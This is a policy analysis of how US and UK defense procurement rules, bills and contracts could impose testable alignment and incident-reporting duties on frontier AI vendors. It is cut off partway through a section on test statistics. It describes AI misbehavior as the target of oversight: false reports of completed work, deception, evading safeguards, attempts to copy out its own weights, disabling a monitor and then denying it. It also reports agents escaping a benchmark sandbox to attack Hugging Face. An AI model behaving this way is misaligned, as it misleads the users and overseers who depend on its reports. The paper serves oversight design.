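# Procurement requirements as a route to enforceable alignment standards for defense AI

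## How the military buys AI, and what an alignment requirement would have to do

Governments now buy artificial intelligence for their armed forces through defense procurement, the process they use to buy military equipment and services from outside suppliers. A few private companies, called frontier labs, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a military that wants to use one must contract with the lab or with a company that resells its product. The contract can include an alignment requirement, which sets out how the model must behave, or what the vendor must test, disclose or fix about its behavior.

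Procurement attracts interest as a way to impose such duties first because the government is such a large customer. The US government buys more goods and services than any other entity in the world, and the Department of Defense (DoD, also styled the Department of War since September 2025) makes more of those purchases than any other agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* (2025). Congress can also tell DoD each year what to ask of its suppliers through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill and one of the few bills that Congress treats as having to pass. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal year 2026 act. Lawmakers have long used the bill for broader purposes. For instance, the 2019 act effectively barred the government from using equipment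 from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

The United States still had no general federal statute on frontier AI in late 2026, though one would be a more obvious tool than procurement rules. That October, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed reporting duties for DoD's large AI contractors. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described the plan as a way to use DoD's purchasing power ahead of wider rules for the industry.

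Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, thinks this asks too much of contracts. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), she calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and objects that a contract, unlike a statute, binds only its signatories. It therefore matters a good deal who signs and under which rules.

### The rulebook and the agreements outside it

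Most federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which took effect in 1984. DoD adds its own supplement, the DFARS. Both govern officials, who bind companies to the government's terms by putting standard clauses in their contracts. Part 52 of the FAR contains its numbered clauses, and the other parts set out when a contracting officer must or may insert each one. One clause, for example, allows the government to end a fixed-price contract by written notice whenever that is in its interest. If an official leaves out a required clause, a court may in some circumstances read it into the contract.

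This mechanism is attractive for an alignment requirement because officials would write the clause once and every later contract of the same kind would contain it. But it is slow. According to the Congressional Research Service, amending the FAR can take months to years, and an amendment generally applies only to contracts signed afterwards. As of May 2026, defense procurement had no single comprehensive AI clause. *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (National Law Review, 2026) instead describes a convergence of older rules on cybersecurity, data rights, export controls and similar matters.

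The procurement rules are changing. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* reports that by September 2026 the officials who maintain the FAR had opened eight of the 12 rulemakings that will rewrite all of it. Nearly all agencies already work from interim versions of the new text. DoD has applied its own interim rewrite of the DFARS since February 1, 2026, according to Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*. Some of the biggest changes for suppliers reduce the requirements in FAR Part 12, which covers commercial products. Part 12 matters most for AI because federal agencies most commonly buy AI as ordinary commercial software under it, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026).

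Clauses can also reach companies that never deal with the government. The FAR does not apply to subcontracts, so an agency requires the main contractor to repeat certain clauses in its own contracts with subcontractors, a practice called flow-down. Not every clause flows down, and the government cannot directly enforce the ones that do against the subcontractor. If a lab supplied its model as a subcontractor and broke a flowed-down duty to report dangerous behavior, DoD would have to raise the breach with the main contractor and depend on that company to pursue the lab.

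DoD can buy AI outside the FAR by using an agreement called an Other Transaction (OT). *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, describes the two sides as starting from a "blank sheet of paper". Congress created the authority to use OTs in 1989 for DoD's research agency and later extended it to the whole department. To use an OT for a prototype, DoD must meet one of four conditions. The easiest for an AI lab is that at least one participant does not typically do business with the government. If the prototype succeeds, DoD can award the production work to the same company without a new competition, through either another OT or a standard contract.

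DoD committed $1.8 billion through OTs in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025, the Secretary of Defense made them the default for programs on DoD's software acquisition pathway. But 10 of the 18 weapon programs that GAO examined planned to return to standard contracts for production, because officials wanted more insight into costs and less risk of overpaying.

An official negotiating an OT could include a detailed testing duty without waiting for any rulemaking. But OTs don't include such a duty by default. They also don't include a default means of enforcing one, because the statute that governs disputes under ordinary federal contracts does not cover OTs.

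### How a model reaches a military user

In the simplest arrangement, DoD signs an agreement directly with the developer. On July 14, 2025, DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of this kind to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Their stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out multi-step tasks rather than only answering questions (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic's and OpenAI's awards were both prototype OTs, and Anthropic's had a two-year term.

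A defense contract's maximum value can far exceed the amount the government has committed to pay. The War Department's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's award at $200 million, but only $1,999,998, or one percent, was committed at signing. By the end of March 2026, DoD had extended the agreement to June 2027, but the sum committed was still about $2.0 million, according to contract data in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*. OpenAI may earn more from DoD through other agreements. Still, any estimate of the government's leverage over a lab should consider what DoD has committed to that lab, not just the size of the defense budget.

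DoD can also get a model as part of another company's product. Anthropic's model Claude reached classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the defense software company Palantir. DoD signs a contract with Palantir, and Palantir signs a separate commercial agreement with Anthropic. Tillipman points out that the rights and restrictions are then spread across several contracts, so the developer's own agreement with the government may not determine how soldiers use the model. Anthropic supplied DoD both ways at once, through a direct OT and through Palantir's platform.

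The remaining route runs through a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft, which hosts the model on its own infrastructure and sells access to it. DoD signs with the provider, and the provider has its own terms with the developer. The advantage of this route is that a lab without its own accredited system can use the provider's. DoD grades cloud systems by "Impact Level". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) explains that level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, level 6 classified data, and level 7 top secret and other highly sensitive material. A single deal can also combine routes. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that, under Anthropic and Palantir's partnership, Claude would run in a Palantir system rated at level 6 and hosted by Amazon.

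The route also affects who can observe the model and change it after delivery. OpenAI says its classified deployment is cloud-only and that it keeps control of the safety software around the model. In a working paper, Tillipman (2026) argues that this control may limit the military in practice more than the written restrictions Anthropic had asked for. Developers have far less control over open models. Scale AI, for example, offers the military a version of Meta's open-source Llama. Once a contractor holds its own copy, the original developer may have no means of monitoring it and no contract under which anyone could ask it to.

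In May 2026 DoD announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They include model developers, a chipmaker and cloud providers. Anthropic, which was in open dispute with DoD over limits on military use, was not among them. According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the companies will deploy their technology at levels 6 and 7 "for lawful operational use".

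Little else about the agreements is public. DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight already had authorization to operate on classified networks. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Secretary of Defense asking for the full text of all eight agreements and whether their terms were identical. She complained that DoD had given neither Congress nor the public any meaningful detail about testing or safeguards (Warren, 2026). The public record therefore does not show whether any of these agreements contains an alignment requirement.

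### Behavior, security and permitted use

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and legitimate users intend, including when no one is watching or testing it. That last condition is the hardest for a buyer to verify, because an officer can judge a model's answers during a demonstration but not how it will act thousands of tasks later, when no one is checking.

Alignment is also different from competence. Suppose a model searches satellite images for armored vehicles. If it mistakes a truck for a tank in a blurred picture, it has made an ordinary error. If it skips half the images but reports that it searched them all, because its training rewarded reports that looked complete, it has departed from what its users want, and better image recognition will not fix the problem. An alignment requirement concerns this second kind of failure.

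Contracts and bills often mix alignment with security, which means protecting the model from theft and tampering. A foreign intelligence service might copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or corrupt its training data so that it overlooks one type of vehicle. Contracts and bills also mix alignment with permitted use, which is what the buyer may do with the model. For example, a contract might forbid DoD to run the image-searching model on footage of American protesters. In June 2025 OpenAI announced a limit of this kind for its DoD pilot, requiring every use to be consistent with the company's usage policies.

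The vendor owes the government duties on behavior and security, while the government owes the vendor compliance with limits on use. Meeting one duty is no evidence of meeting another. A lab may guard its weights perfectly and still deliver a model that gives false accounts of its own work. The Banks and Gillibrand proposal, titled the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, shows how easily these subjects get mixed. Much of it concerns who has access to model weights, but Vincent notes that companies would also have to report evasions of safeguards and "unprompted autonomous actions", which are matters of behavior.

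The boundaries blur in places. Corrupted training data is a security failure that shows up as bad behavior, so a good behavioral test might catch it. When a lab trains its model to decline certain military tasks, the refusal is both a behavior and a limit on use. The definition of alignment refers to the intentions of both developers and legitimate users, so it does not settle whose should prevail when they conflict, as they do here. A requirement that covers refusals therefore has to specify whose intentions count. A requirement that a model report its own actions truthfully avoids this problem because developers and users both want that.

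### The links an enforceable requirement needs

To hold a vendor to the truthful-reporting duty, DoD would need to state the duty precisely enough that a breach is recognizable: the model must not report a task as complete when it has not completed it. DoD would also need a test, perhaps several hundred simulated tasks, some of them impossible, with a count of how often the model reports success. The test would have to leave evidence, such as full logs tied to a particular version of the model. That evidence may reveal little about the version now in use, because vendors retrain and update their models after the contract is signed. The National Law Review lists among the open questions whether such a change is routine maintenance or a modification outside the contract's scope.

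Somebody must then check the evidence. The supplier can sign its own statement that it meets the requirement (an attestation), or another party can assess whether it does (a certification). DoD designed the stricter tiers of CMMC, its cybersecurity program for contractors, to use certification. Failure must also carry a penalty that the buyer is willing to apply, such as withheld payment, loss of the contract or, for a knowingly false claim, triple damages under the False Claims Act.

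A requirement can be no stronger than the weakest of these links. A precise duty is only a statement of good intentions without a test, and even an excellent test changes nothing if the contract attaches no consequence to failing it. The requirement can also be weaker than any single link, because all six have to hold at once. If each held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 53 percent of the time.

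Drafting has the least influence over whether officials are willing to enforce a requirement. The official who would have to stop payment or cancel the contract works for the organization that wants the model running. In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who followed that ranking would have a reason to waive a failed alignment test whenever enforcing the requirement would cause delay.

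## What current and proposed rules ask of AI vendors

Most of the defense AI rules Congress has enacted bind DoD itself, and the part that should eventually reach vendors concerns security. In October 2026 DoD began adding a rule about model behavior to its purchasing terms, but that rule comes from a presidential order on political bias. The duties closest to an alignment requirement, such as reporting a model that deceives its users or acts without permission, exist only in bills.

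### What the 2026 defense act requires

The fiscal year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act became law in December 2025. *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) summarizes its main AI provisions, which are in Title XV, on cyberspace matters. Section 1513 is the provision in that title that most directly affects vendors' contracts. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it requires DoD to work with industry and academia on a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI, covering threats such as insiders, poisoned training data and tampering by an adversary. DoD must then apply the resulting practices to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. DoD is to build on existing frameworks, including the NIST SP 800 series of security publications and CMMC, under which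 contractors show that they protect sensitive information.

Congress gave DoD a lot of discretion over how to apply the framework. DoD can amend the DFARS "or take other similar action", which could mean something much weaker. It must also weigh the benefits of better security against "slowing down" AI development. That is reasonable, but Hegseth's January memo ranked speed above perfect alignment, which suggests DoD will favor speed. Basumallik and colleagues think Congress may have to be persistent to get a rigorous analysis. The only date they list for Section 1513 is June 16, 2026, when DoD owed the defense committees a progress update. Section 1513 places no obligations on vendors until DoD writes a contract clause.

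Section 1512 applies to DoD's own systems. It gave DoD until June 2026, 180 days from enactment, to write a cybersecurity and governance policy for all its AI. According to Legis1, the policy must address data poisoning, counterfeit parts, unauthorized access and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The jailbreak requirement brings the policy close to covering model behavior, because a jailbreak test measures what the model does. But the test only imitates users who attack the model, so a model that resists every attack could pass even if it misreports its work to cooperative users.

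Section 1533 comes closest to a behavioral standard in the act. It created a team, led by DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, that must write a standard framework for assessing the AI models DoD uses. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, documentation of how the model was developed, security, and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models DoD is considering buying, and set the depth of each assessment by the risk of the intended use.

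These duties again fall on DoD. They would affect vendors indirectly, for example when an official asks for development documents, and the framework would bind a vendor only if contracting officers wrote its standards into contracts. Congress also set no threshold for models to meet. Basumallik and colleagues partly defend this choice because a number fixed in a statute soon becomes outdated and is hard to change. They are more critical of the terms Congress left undefined, such as "governance structures". Without a definition, it will be hard to show that DoD has failed to create these structures.

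The timetable is slow for a technology in which labs release new frontier models many times a year. The framework is due on June 1, 2027, and DoD has until January 1, 2028 to finish assessing its major systems. OpenAI's prototype agreement with DoD, as extended, runs until June 2027, so it could end in the same month that DoD finishes the framework for judging what it bought.

DoD is updating its procurement faster than it is developing its assessment framework. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered DoD and the intelligence agencies to update their procurement processes within 120 days so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. That deadline fell in early October, almost eight months before the assessment framework is due. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell whether DoD would coordinate the two efforts. If it does not, the assessment team may be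 writing purchasing guidelines for a process that other officials have already settled.

The duty to assess is also limited to "major" systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year within DoD, and it excludes systems still in research or testing. The number of users is a poor measure of risk here. The threshold would cover an office assistant that drafts emails for 5,000 clerks but not a model that recommends targets to 40 analysts. Basumallik and colleagues make the same point about the most powerful systems, which DoD might well restrict to a few users. They also find it unclear how far the framework applies to systems below the threshold.

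In the summer of 2026, DoD had to set up the assessment team by June 1, deliver the Section 1513 update by June 16, and brief Congress by August 1 on a task force for AI "sandboxes", isolated systems where staff can experiment. DoD reports its progress to congressional committees, so outsiders will learn of a missed deadline only if someone in Congress or DoD tells them. Similarly, DoD had until April 1 to create a steering committee on advanced AI, and as of June 30 Basumallik and colleagues had found no public indication of whether it did. DoD had no duty to announce the committee, so the lack of public information does not prove that it missed the deadline.

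The act's firmest rule for AI suppliers bans certain foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, from government use. This kind of rule is easy to enforce because an official only needs to know who made the product and doesn't have to test it. Enforcing a rule about how a model behaves when nobody is watching requires far more evidence.

Congress did use contract language elsewhere in the act. Section 6602(d) requires the intelligence agencies' chief information officer to draft model contract terms for AI. The subjects that WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) quotes are commercial: data rights, less dependence on proprietary information, and competition between suppliers. The act also calls for testing standards that evaluate the "safety", "lawfulness" and "trustworthiness" of AI for common uses such as translation and object recognition.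 Model terms could require vendors to meet standards like these, and would save contracting officers from each having to write their own clause.

### A rule on model behavior that is already in force

The behavioral rule that DoD does apply began with "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an executive order that Trump signed in July 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the order restricts federal agencies to large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means the model answers factual questions truthfully and admits uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means the developer has not deliberately built partisan judgments into the model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

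In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the DoD memo that followed, dated October 20, 2026. John Tenaglia, who heads DoD's contracting policy, wrote to acquisition leaders that compliance was mandatory and attached three templates. The office that needs the model uses one to choose which transparency requirements to apply. Another contains language for the solicitation, the document that invites bids, and lists the documentation a vendor must supply. The third contains wording that officials can place in the contract's description of the work.

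DoD has a working method for turning a statement about model behavior into contract text. It issued its templates for the neutrality rule 15 months after the president's order, without needing a statutory amendment. DoD could add an alignment requirement the same way. For example, the contract template could include the duty from the previous section not to report unfinished tasks as complete, and the solicitation template could require test logs. An alignment requirement so far lacks the presidential support that the neutrality rule had.

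On the civilian side, the General Services Administration, which runs purchasing programs for the whole government, published a draft AI clause in March 2026 and issued a version of it around October 1.

The truth-seeking principle only partly overlaps with alignment. If an analyst asks a model how many of 1,000 satellite images it has searched, a false answer would arguably breach the principle, because the question is factual. The principle applies less clearly if the model works alone overnight and files a false summary that nobody specifically requested, because the order is about responses to users' prompts. The principle also doesn't cover actions, so a model could answer every question truthfully and still delete files without permission.

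Neutrality is harder to verify than truthfulness because the rule depends on what the developer intended. A lopsided answer could come from a deliberate choice or an accident of the training data, and officials can't tell which from the answer alone. This may be one reason DoD relies so heavily on documents, in which a vendor can describe its intentions and training methods. Officials must get enough information from the contractor to decide whether the model complies, and most of it comes from the vendor's paperwork. DoD would have to measure whether the model's answers are true, but Harper's account of the templates mentions only documentation and no test.

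The amount of paperwork also depends on who is selling. An attachment to the memo acknowledges that more information is generally available from companies closer to the original developer. A lab that sells directly to DoD can describe how it trained its model, while a company like Palantir can pass on only what the model's developer has told it. DoD may therefore know least about models that reach it through the longest supply chains, unless its contracts require each company to pass the information along.

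A footnote in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) exempts from the rule models that an agency obtains under a free, open-source license, though the agency should still perform due diligence on them. The exemption makes practical sense, since a free download involves no vendor who could agree to contract terms. But it also means that a behavioral rule enforced through contracts will cover less of the military's AI as the military uses more open models.

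Crowell & Moring warn vendors that a breach could lead to contract termination or legal exposure. Tenaglia's memo describes the templates as flexible, so that each part of DoD can tailor the language to the context and risk of a purchase. Two offices could therefore buy the same model under the same mandatory principle but hold its vendor to quite different terms.

### Bills that would make vendors report bad behavior

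Senator Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on June 2, 2026. The bill covers behavior, security and use, but only Section 5 puts duties on vendors. That section would require DoD to include a clause in its AI contracts obliging frontier AI contractors to report "covered incidents".

Several kinds of covered incident are ordinary security failures, such as theft of model weights, spying by a foreign adversary, a compromised supplier and corrupted training data. The item on weight theft also covers cases in which a model tries to copy out its own weights or break into the systems that hold them. Another passage covers "materially concerning model behavior", and its examples include deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorized autonomous action. That passage also covers large increases in certain capabilities, such as cyberattack and automated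 research toward more powerful AI.

The contractor would have 72 hours after discovery to report most security incidents, including a model's attempt to take its own weights, and seven days for concerning behavior. For example, if a lab's model switched off a monitoring program during a test and then denied it, the lab would have a week to send DoD a description of the incident, the model and environment involved, the possible effect on DoD's missions, and the lab's response. DoD would forward the report to the contracting officer, among others, and would have another seven days to notify the armed services committees of Congress. Lawmakers would thus hear of the incident within about two weeks of its discovery, which is valuable because DoD itself may not want to act on it.

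The duty would be broad in some respects. It would apply to any model that the contractor develops, trains or hosts, so a lab would have to report on models it had never sold to DoD. Covered contracts would include any "other agreement" to supply AI, which would bring in the Other Transactions that DoD has used for its frontier AI prototypes. Unlike a typical change to procurement rules, the clause would also reach existing contracts, within 90 days of enactment.

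The bill requires the contractor to report concerning behavior only if it has not "previously disclosed" such behavior to DoD. This exception covers deception but not a model's attempts to take its own weights, which the contractor would have to report every time. The bill does not specify how detailed the earlier disclosure must be. A lab could tell DoD at signing that its model sometimes gives false accounts of its work, then argue that this disclosure covered every later case, including a much worse one in a live operation. DoD could close this gap in the guidance the bill requires, for instance by treating a more frequent or more serious form of a known behavior as new.

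The Secretary of Defense would also decide who must report. The bill defines a frontier model as one that the Secretary designates as significant for national security, and it sets no deadline for designations. A Secretary who disliked the reporting duty could comply while designating very few models. The bill also lacks an explicit flow-down rule, which would extend the duty to subcontractors. A lab that supplies its model through Palantir might therefore not have to report, and Palantir cannot report incidents the lab has not disclosed. DoD might fix this when it revises the DFARS, which the bill requires within 180 days.

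The bill omits two elements of an enforceable requirement, a duty to test and a penalty for reporting late or not at all. Because Section 5 does not require testing, DoD would learn only what the contractor happens to discover, which could discourage contractors from looking. If a contractor failed to report on time, DoD would have to rely on its ordinary remedies for breach of contract or, under an Other Transaction, on whatever remedies the parties had negotiated.

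Before DoD used AI in a "high-consequence" application, such as support for lethal targeting, the bill would require an official of at least Under Secretary rank, or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to confirm in writing that DoD had completed realistic tests. The listed criteria, such as performance, reliability and resilience, mostly describe competence. But the bill would also require continuous monitoring after deployment and logs that investigators could audit, which an official would need to compare a model's account of its work with what it actually did.

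Other sections would limit DoD's use of AI. For example, DoD could not use it to select targets for nuclear weapons or to track people in the United States, subject to exceptions. Congress would be writing into law some of the limits that labs have tried to negotiate with DoD, which has been pressing vendors to accept any lawful use of their models.

Gillibrand's October bill with Senator Banks focuses on reporting. According to Vincent, DoD would have 180 days to issue regulations for companies that meet certain conditions, including having AI deals worth $100 million or more. Those companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and past incidents, including the concerning behaviors mentioned in the previous section. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete.

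In practice this certification is a self-attestation. A company that knowingly signed a false one might still face a claim under the False Claims Act. The certification would also give DoD a file on each vendor that someone has to keep current, whereas an incident report describes a single event and may be out of date after the next model update.

Whether the $100 million threshold covers its main targets depends on how DoD defines "worth." OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, but DoD had committed only about $2.0 million to it by March 2026. If "worth" means the ceiling, the four labs that won awards in 2025 qualify on those agreements alone. If it means committed money, OpenAI would need other deals to qualify. A threshold based on what a model is used for would avoid this question and also cover small contracts for dangerous uses.

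The Banks and Gillibrand bill and S. 4656 would both give companies 72 hours to report incidents such as stolen weights, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying conduct. Vincent reports that under the Banks and Gillibrand bill, the seven days would start when the company discovers that the problem is material. Under S. 4656, they could also start when the company discovers behavior that a reasonable person would consider likely to be material, so a company could not postpone its deadline by taking months to decide whether a problem is serious.

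Congress could combine the two bills, but it would have to be careful with the exception in S. 4656 for behavior that was "previously disclosed". The Banks and Gillibrand bill would have vendors list past concerning behavior in their regular filings. Anything on that list might then fall under the exception, so later cases would need no incident report, and vendors that disclosed more would file fewer urgent reports.

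### The unfinished 2027 act

Either bill would most naturally pass as part of the next annual defense act. Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, reported on July 23, 2026 that the House had approved its version 216 to 212, largely along party lines. The Senate's bill, S. 4784, dates from June 15, according to BillTrack50's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, still had to compare the full House's bill with a Senate committee's draft. None of the provisions below binds anyone until both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law.

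The House plan includes an AI incident and vulnerability reporting program, listed as Section 1501 in a House Armed Services Committee draft. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* explains that DoD and contractor personnel would have a way to report certain incidents, including an AI system that "operates outside approved guardrails". That could include a model that ignores an instruction to stop, even if it does no harm, provided someone had approved the limit beforehand. The program would collect reports from people who use the system at work, whereas the two Senate bills depend on what the vendor finds. A soldier may notice a failure that the lab's tests missed, but would struggle to spot a false report that looks complete.

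The same draft contains a framework for the rapid deployment of AI models. Section 803 of the House bill would limit which FAR and DFARS clauses apply to commercial products, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). This could affect any future AI clause, because agencies mostly buy AI as ordinary commercial software. Depending on the final wording, DoD could spend years writing a security clause under the 2026 act and then be unable to apply it to many of its AI purchases. Field considers the House more pro-industry on contracting and the Senate sometimes more rigid.

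The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the bill does more about testing. According to the committee's summary, it would put DoD's review process for autonomous weapons and AI capabilities into law, with testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports. It would also have DoD write security standards for AI agents and set up a department-wide system to deploy them "at scale and speed". Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons are much more detailed than the House's. These rules would bind DoD rather than vendors, who would encounter them mainly as requests for evidence.

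Members of Congress also differ over whether vendors should have any duty. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described defense bill language that would require AI contractors to report possible insider threats. Representative Jackson of Texas's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) would address the same problem by having DoD issue guidance on staff vetting, access controls and monitoring within 180 days, but contractors would not have to adopt any of it. Under guidance like this, DoD could tell a lab that its safeguards were weak but could not treat the weakness as a breach of contract.

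The table sets out the main instruments by who bears the duty and what would back it up.

| Instrument | Duty | Timing | Evidence | Penalty for vendors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 act, Section 1512 | DoD writes a policy for its AI systems | June 2026 | DoD's policy | None | Security |
| 2026 act, Section 1513 | DoD writes security standards and applies them to AI contractors | Progress update due June 16, 2026 | Probably CMMC-style checks | Depends on the future clause | Security |
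| 2026 act, Section 1533 | DoD writes an assessment framework and assesses major systems | June 2027 and January 2028 | DoD's assessments | None unless contracts adopt the standards | Behavior, competence and security |
| DoD neutrality guidance | Vendors document that models are truthful and neutral | Memo dated October 20, 2026 | Vendor documents | Possible termination | Behavior |
| S. 4656 (bill) | Vendors report incidents; DoD tests and limits its own use | 72 hours or seven days after discovery | Vendor reports; DoD's tests and logs | None stated | Behavior, security and use |
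| Banks-Gillibrand (bill) | Large vendors disclose practices and incidents | Every 90 days; 72 hours or seven days for incidents | Vendor attestations and reports | Possible False Claims Act liability | Mostly security, some behavior |
| 2027 act, House version | DoD sets up a program for reporting AI incidents | Not yet law | Reports from DoD and contractor personnel | Not settled | Behavior and security |
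| 2027 act, Senate committee version | DoD follows statutory rules on testing and prohibited uses | Not yet law | DoD's tests and incident records | Not settled | Use, competence and security |

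## Writing an alignment duty that can be tested

None of the American rules and bills described so far limits how often a vendor's model may misbehave. The bills would make vendors report bad behavior, and under its neutrality guidance, DoD asks for documents about a principle as loose as "truth-seeking". A contract could go further by setting a result the model must achieve, naming tests the vendor must run, or requiring the vendor to disclose any misbehavior it finds. Or it could require a reasoned argument that the model is safe enough for its job, which DoD must accept before anyone uses the model. The choice determines what counts as a breach, and therefore what DoD would have to prove before withholding payment.

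### What would count as a breach

For the truthful-reporting duty, a contract that sets a result might allow the model to report unfinished tasks as complete in fewer than 1 percent of runs on an agreed set of tasks. A vendor whose model does so in 3 percent of runs would be in breach, however carefully it trained the model. Setting a result comes closest to what DoD wants, and officials don't need to understand the training. But a vendor may refuse to guarantee a rate that it doesn't know how to control, and somebody still has to measure the rate.

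A process duty is much easier to enforce. The contract names a test, and the vendor must run it before each release and hand over the logs. A vendor that skips the test or runs a shortened version is in breach, and DoD can prove it from the records. Labs already do some of this work for their own purposes. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on "Blocker Deception" and a change log. The drawback is that the vendor only promised to run the test, so it isn't in breach even if its model does terribly.

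Under a disclosure duty, the vendor is in breach if it finds a reportable problem and doesn't report it in time. DoD therefore has to prove what the vendor knew and when. S. 4656, the U.S. Senate bill on incident reports, would help a little by requiring DoD to publish examples of reportable incidents and the factors that make an incident material.

Sometimes an outsider is the first to make a problem public. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16, five days before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. If a vendor in that position had seven days to report, DoD would need to know when the vendor's staff first noticed the problem to judge whether the vendor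 met the deadline. Most of the evidence for that would be in the vendor's own records.

If the contract requires a safety argument, DoD can prove a breach when the vendor never delivers one or supports it with false evidence. It is less clear what should happen when the vendor delivers an honest argument that DoD finds weak. The contract could treat this like a late delivery, with no payment until the argument is good enough. But officials would then decide what counts as good enough, and the vendor will want some limit on their discretion.

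### Safety arguments in British defense procurement

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) already asks for arguments of this kind in the form of safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular job in a particular setting. MOD's 2024 directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, extends the practice to AI. Staff must analyze safety risks unique to AI and include them in the safety case for the wider system.

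For a model that searches satellite images, the safety case might start from the claim that images skipped by the model will not cause analysts to miss a vehicle. The evidence might include test results and a separate program that counts the images the model opens and compares the count with the model's report. This program works even if the model's report is false. The supplier can count safeguards outside the model toward a safety case, but not toward meeting a limit on the model's own failure rate.

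JSP 936 instructs MOD staff. *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI rules, lists it as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector. It applies to suppliers through their contracts. MOD teams must require suppliers to show that they can deliver a product to a level of confidence suited to its use. For a safety-related machine learning model, suppliers must show that they have the right people, processes and experience, and provide evidence for the safety argument.

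Suppliers that build on other companies' software must also develop "compelling arguments" that this has not undermined confidence in the result. A company like Palantir would have to explain why MOD should trust a model that another company trained. The directive requires a documented origin for all training and test data, which is hard to provide for a frontier model trained on a large part of the internet.

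JSP 936 is weaker on the terms that would let MOD check a supplier's claims later. Contracts "should" consider access to data, algorithms and models, but the directive uses "should" to mean recommended rather than compulsory. It also sets no general pass mark, because MOD thought the technologies too varied for prescriptive rules. It does offer a useful benchmark where AI replaces a human or an older system, because the safety argument can then be that the risk is no greater than before. MOD could apply this to truthful reporting by measuring how often human analysts sign off searches they have not finished, and asking that the model do no worse.

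If the remaining uncertainty is too great, MOD must not adopt the AI. That gives suppliers a reason to argue their case well, but only before the purchase, and only if officials are willing to go without the product. The approach also depends on whether engineers can define the conditions in which the AI has performed acceptably. They can do this for a program that recognizes tanks in daylight photographs, but it is much harder for a general-purpose model that might do tasks as different as drafting an email and reorganizing a database.

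MOD acknowledged in 2024 that the directive was in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. According to UK Defence Journal, each major MOD organization has since appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a newer practitioner's handbook as an important indication of how MOD expects suppliers to produce evidence. But outsiders can't easily judge how strict MOD is in practice. *Supporting Resources*, part of a discussion tool made with MOD's research laboratory, describes the directive's risk assessment toolkit as unavailable to the general public.

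### How many runs a test needs

Whether a failure rate appears in the contract itself or as evidence in a safety case, someone has to estimate it from a limited number of runs. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of runs and each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is then

(1 − p)^n

To show with 95 percent confidence that a model's failure rate is below p, a tester needs the model to pass enough runs without a failure that a model that fails at rate p would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all.

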